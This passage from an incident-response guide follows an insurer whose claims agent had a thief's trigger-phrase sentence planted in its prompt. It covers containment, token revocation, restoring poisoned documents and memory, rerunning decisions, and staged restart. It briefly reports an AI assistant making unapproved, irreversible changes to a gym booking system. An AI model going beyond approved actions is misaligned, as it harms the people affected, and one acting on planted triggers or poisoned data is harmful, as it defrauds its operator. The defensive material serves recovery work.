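| 4. Restore approved settings | Replaces whatever he changed | The review needs a clean agent |
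| 5. Check connected services | Looks for other changes, keys and accounts | He may have left another way in |
| 6. Review decisions | Reruns the affected claims and corrects mistakes | The insurer now knows what he changed and when |
| 7. Restart in stages | Returns the agent's powers gradually | The repair may be incomplete |

Steps 3 to 5 overlap in practice, because finding another account sends staff back to step 3.

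This order combines recommendations from several bodies because official guidance is unfinished. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is a preliminary draft. *AI Incident Management*, a presentation by Raunak and Cihon (May 2026), describes plans at NIST to update incident-response practices for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

### Stopping the agent or only part of it

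The thief's sentence causes about one false payment an hour, so each extra hour the agent runs costs the insurer roughly $180. Stopping the agent holds up 1,200 claims a day, including 840 that should succeed. If the 20 employees took them all, each would have 100 claims a day instead of 40. On these figures, stopping the agent does more harm than letting it run with the sentence in place. But when the employee finds the sentence, nobody knows whether it is the thief's only change, and the developer role could have let him make much worse ones.

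The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends isolating the smallest possible part of a system. It warns that organisations unable to see what went wrong tend to shut everything down. If the insurer could show that the thief had affected only phone claims, it could send those 300 claims a day to employees, who would each handle 15 more, and let a clean agent decide the other 900. It can't show this on the first morning, so it holds all automatic payments for two days while it investigates. It still accepts claims, and employees handle the urgent ones first.

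Which decisions to hold depends on the harm. If the thief had made the agent refuse valid claims, the insurer could hold the refusals and keep paying approved claims. A public authority whose agent decides benefits might continue existing payments and hold only new decisions, because a family may need the money for rent that week. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends designing agents to keep partly working when some functions fail, and prioritising reversibility over efficiency.

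These choices are hard to make well in the middle of an incident. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Its list of policy topics includes who makes the decisions and when to watch an intruder instead of cutting him off. Watching the thief in the insurer's system for another day might reveal his other accounts, but it would cost $4,320 and leave him with a powerful credential.

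### Copying the evidence before cleaning up

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group within the standards organisation OASIS, recommends making forensic copies before containment. Payments can still be stopped before the copies are made, because a hold in the payment system changes nothing inside the agent. Resetting the agent's memory, which the framework lists among its containment measures, should wait until after copying because it would erase any notes the thief planted.

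The insurer should copy the live prompt and its stored versions, the guardrails, the workflow rules, the tool code and the memory. It should also copy the policy documents from both the original library and the index that the agent searches. It should list open sessions and existing keys before revoking any of them. Staff should record a hash of each copy and who made it, so they can later show that nobody altered it. Lawyers may need the copies within days if the incident counts as a reportable personal data breach.

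### When a cancelled credential stops working

At ten in the morning, the insurer disables the publisher's account that the thief used and revokes its refresh tokens. Whether the thief's access token also stops working depends on its type. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two types. The first is a reference that the service checks with the authorisation server at every request, so the service detects the revocation the next time the thief uses the token. The second is self-contained. The service checks it without contacting the authorisation server and accepts it until it expires, unless the server has a separate way to notify the service of the revocation.

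The standard requires authorisation servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that Microsoft 365 access tokens can't be revoked and last an hour by default. Microsoft acknowledges customers' concerns about the delay before access ends, and offers continuous access evaluation, which can end access almost immediately in applications that support it.

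Browser sessions are a separate problem because a website usually issues its own session token when somebody logs in through Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft can't directly revoke that token, and the website may not check back with Microsoft while the token is valid.

| What the thief holds at 10:00 | When it stops working |
|---|---|
| The publisher's password | 10:00 |
| A refresh token | 10:00, or slightly later if some servers are slow to learn of the change |
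| An access token that the service looks up | His next request, if the insurer's provider cancels it too |
| A self-contained access token issued at 9:50 for one hour | 10:50 |
| A 12-hour session on the prompt library's website, opened at 8:00 | 20:00, unless somebody ends it there |
| A second key that he created | When somebody finds and deletes it |

If the insurer restored the prompt at 10:15, the thief could use the self-contained token to change it again at 10:30. Staff should therefore end the website sessions and block all publishing until the last token expires.

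They should also test whether the revocation worked. Under the OAuth standard, a server sends the same success response for an invalid token as for one it has just revoked, so an employee who pasted the wrong string would see no error. The revocation request also has to come from the application that holds the token, so to cut off the outside meeting-notes assistant, the insurer would instead withdraw the developer's consent through its mail and file provider.

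Revoking all credentials at once can interrupt work. CISA warns that revoking refresh tokens may disrupt operations because users must log in again. At the insurer, a program that updates documents overnight might also stop, and nobody would be there to restart it.

### Restoring prompts, documents and memory

None of these cancellations removes anything that the thief wrote, so staff have to restore the prompt, documents and notes separately.

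The prompt is the easiest part to restore because the insurer keeps an approved copy. For a Bedrock agent, Elastic recommends returning the instructions, tools, connected agents and alias to a known good version, then running PrepareAgent again. If someone corrects the draft but skips that command, the altered configuration stays in use.

NIST recommends verifying the integrity of backups before using them. If the insurer kept only the last seven nightly backups, all of them would contain the thief's sentence by day nine. An older, signed copy would be much safer than the newest backup.

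If the thief has altered a policy document, the insurer needs to correct both the original and the indexed copy that the agent searches. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends removing the poisoned data and rebuilding the index entries made from it. The insurer can then look up the phone policy with the agent's search tool and compare the passages it returns with the approved text.

The agent's memory has no approved version to restore. If the agent writes one note for each claim it decides alone, returning to a snapshot from before the thief's change would remove 10,800 notes, nearly all of them legitimate. The insurer could instead move those notes to where the agent can't access them, and restore the ones whose claims pass the review. Employees should still read a sample of the notes being restored, since a note can be false even when the decision on its claim was right.

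### Checking connected services

Staff next follow the map outwards from the publisher's account. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests using the logs to check which tools the AI system called, whether data left the organisation, and whether anybody enabled plugins or broadened permissions. At the insurer, the search should also cover new keys, the build system and the other agents' memories.

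The search has to cover how the attacker got in, because if malware on the publisher's laptop stole her login, it will steal the new one too. Cleaning that laptop may not be enough. According to Binance's account of its 2026 theft, the company replaced an engineer's infected computer and credentials, but the attackers later got into his new computer through a colleague's computer and an internal AI tool.

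### Dating the first change

The change log gives the time of the edit, but the review should start when the edit began to affect claims. If the thief saved his sentence at 22:15 on a Sunday and published it at midnight, the agent used the old prompt for the claims it decided in between.

The log of prompts is better evidence. The program that compares live prompts with the approved copy can also check every logged request and find the first one that doesn't match. It should keep searching further back, because the thief may have tried a different sentence a month earlier and removed it. For an altered document, the review covers decisions made from the time the altered text reached the index. For a planted note, it covers only the decisions for which the agent read the note.

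At the insurer, the first altered request came just after midnight, nine days ago:

9 × 1,200 = 10,800 automatic decisions,

9 × 24 = 216 altered decisions.

Without that log, the insurer would have to start its review from the date of the last copy of the prompt it knew to be clean. If that copy were 14 days old, the review would grow to 16,800 decisions, and the insurer would find no additional false payments.

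### Rerunning 10,800 decisions

NIST's draft entries on recovery cover restoring models, data and software, but don't mention the decisions a system made while compromised. The insurer has to design its own process for reviewing those decisions.

The insurer has read the thief's sentence and knows his secret phrase, so it can begin by searching for every claim that contains the phrase. But some of those claims may have deserved payment anyway, and the search would miss the effects of any change that staff haven't discovered. The insurer therefore also reruns all 10,800 claims, including the refused ones, through a clean copy of the agent that can't make payments.

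A fair rerun repeats the original conditions except for whatever the thief altered.

| What the insurer must have recorded | How the rerun uses it |
|---|---|
| The claim and its attachments | Exactly as the customer sent them |
| Model version and settings | The same, if the provider still offers that version |
| System prompt, guardrails and workflow rules | The approved versions for that day |
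| Policy passages that the agent retrieved | The same passages, unless they differ from the approved documents |
| Notes read from memory | Only those from before the first change |
| Results from tools, such as the customer's record | What the tool returned that day, unless the thief had altered the tool |
| The agent's answer and action | For comparison with the new answer |

Reviewers can easily forget to reuse the original tool results when they rerun a decision. If a customer's cover ended last Friday, a rerun that looked up her record today would refuse a claim that was valid when she made it.

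The Coalition for Secure AI includes the model version, retrieved documents and tool calls among the details to log. It also advises keeping the model's raw output, because a rerun may not reproduce it. Some decisions will therefore differ without any tampering. If the rerun catches all 216 altered decisions and differs by chance on 1% of the rest, it flags

216 + 1% × 10,584 ≈ 322 decisions,

of which 216 ÷ 322 ≈ 67% were altered.

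Employees then have 322 claims to read instead of 10,800. At 15 minutes each, that takes about 80 hours. If the provider had retired the model and its replacement disagreed on 5% of the unaltered claims, the rerun would flag about 745 decisions, and only 29% of them would involve altered claims. The insurer should ask how long the provider will keep each model version available.

Running every claim three times and taking the majority answer would remove only some of the chance differences. Others arise because the agent's original answer was the unusual one, and the insurer can't repeat the original run. Those cases are still worth reviewing, because the original answer may have been wrong.

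The other 7,200 claims from those nine days went to employees, who read summaries that the altered agent had written. The insurer can search these claims for the phrase too, and have different employees review a sample without the summaries.

### Correcting the decisions

The 216 wrongful payments total

216 × $180 = $38,880.

An employee should confirm each case before the insurer demands the money back. The agent approved 7,560 of the unaltered claims, so at 1% the rerun would wrongly flag about 76 honest customers. Even in a confirmed case, a customer who used the phrase innocently is in a different position from one who got it from the thief.

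The remaining 30 or so chance differences are claims that the agent refused and the rerun approved. The thief had nothing to do with them, but the insurer may owe these customers money. If the thief had made the agent refuse sound claims, there would be 216 more such customers, and the insurer should deal with them before it pursues any overpayments. Paying the claim late may not be enough, because a customer may have borrowed money for a new phone, missed work without one, or cancelled the policy. The insurer should contact all of them itself, because people who trusted the refusal see no reason to complain.

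Some actions can't be undone, or can't be undone by the agent that took them. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discusses an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. No thief was involved and the harm was small, but an agent that allocated hospital appointments could do the same to a patient. An organisation can only compensate people for such actions, which is a good reason to require an employee's approval first. ASD recommends classifying an agent's actions by reversibility as well as likely impact.

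Bad decisions can also affect other systems after the agent is repaired. Suppose the insurer retrains a fraud filter every week, using approved claims as examples of honest ones. At least one retraining during the nine days would have included some of the thief's claims, and the filter may have learned to treat his phrase as a sign of honesty. Restoring the agent's prompt wouldn't fix the filter. The insurer would have to go back to the last version from before the thief's change, correct the claim records and retrain the filter. It can do this only if it recorded which data each version was trained on. Staff should also correct any reports that used the false approvals and notify outside companies that received the data.

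### Restarting in stages

The Digital Transformation Agency recommends mechanisms for returning an agent to its last known safe state, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a phased restoration with extra monitoring. If the insurer returned only a tenth of the claims to the agent at first, the other 1,080 a day would pile up. The insurer can instead let the agent decide every claim, delay the payments, and have a separate clean copy of the agent decide the same claims for comparison.

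| Stage | When the agent's payments go out | What employees check |
|---|---|---|
| One night | Never | The agent's answers to test claims |
| Next two days | After 24 hours | 120 random decisions a day, and every disagreement between the copies |
| Following week | Immediately if the copies agree | 60 random decisions a day, and every disagreement |
| After that | Immediately | The usual nightly comparison |

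By chance alone, the copies would disagree on about 12 claims a day, so the second stage gives each employee six or seven extra claims. The random checks matter because both copies might share a fault, such as an altered document that staff missed. If such a fault still affected 24 of the 1,200 claims, a random 120 would miss all of them with probability

0.9²⁴ ≈ 8%.

Over two days the probability falls below 1%. The sample must include phone claims. A thief who knows the insurer has found him may stop sending claims with his phrase, so a week without such claims is weaker evidence than a prompt that matches its approved copy.

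NIST's draft recommends defining triggers for rolling back an AI component, and the insurer should likewise decide in advance what would send the agent back a stage. One unexplained change to the prompt should be enough to do so. If there are an unusual number of disagreements, the insurer should hold the payments until an employee has read them.
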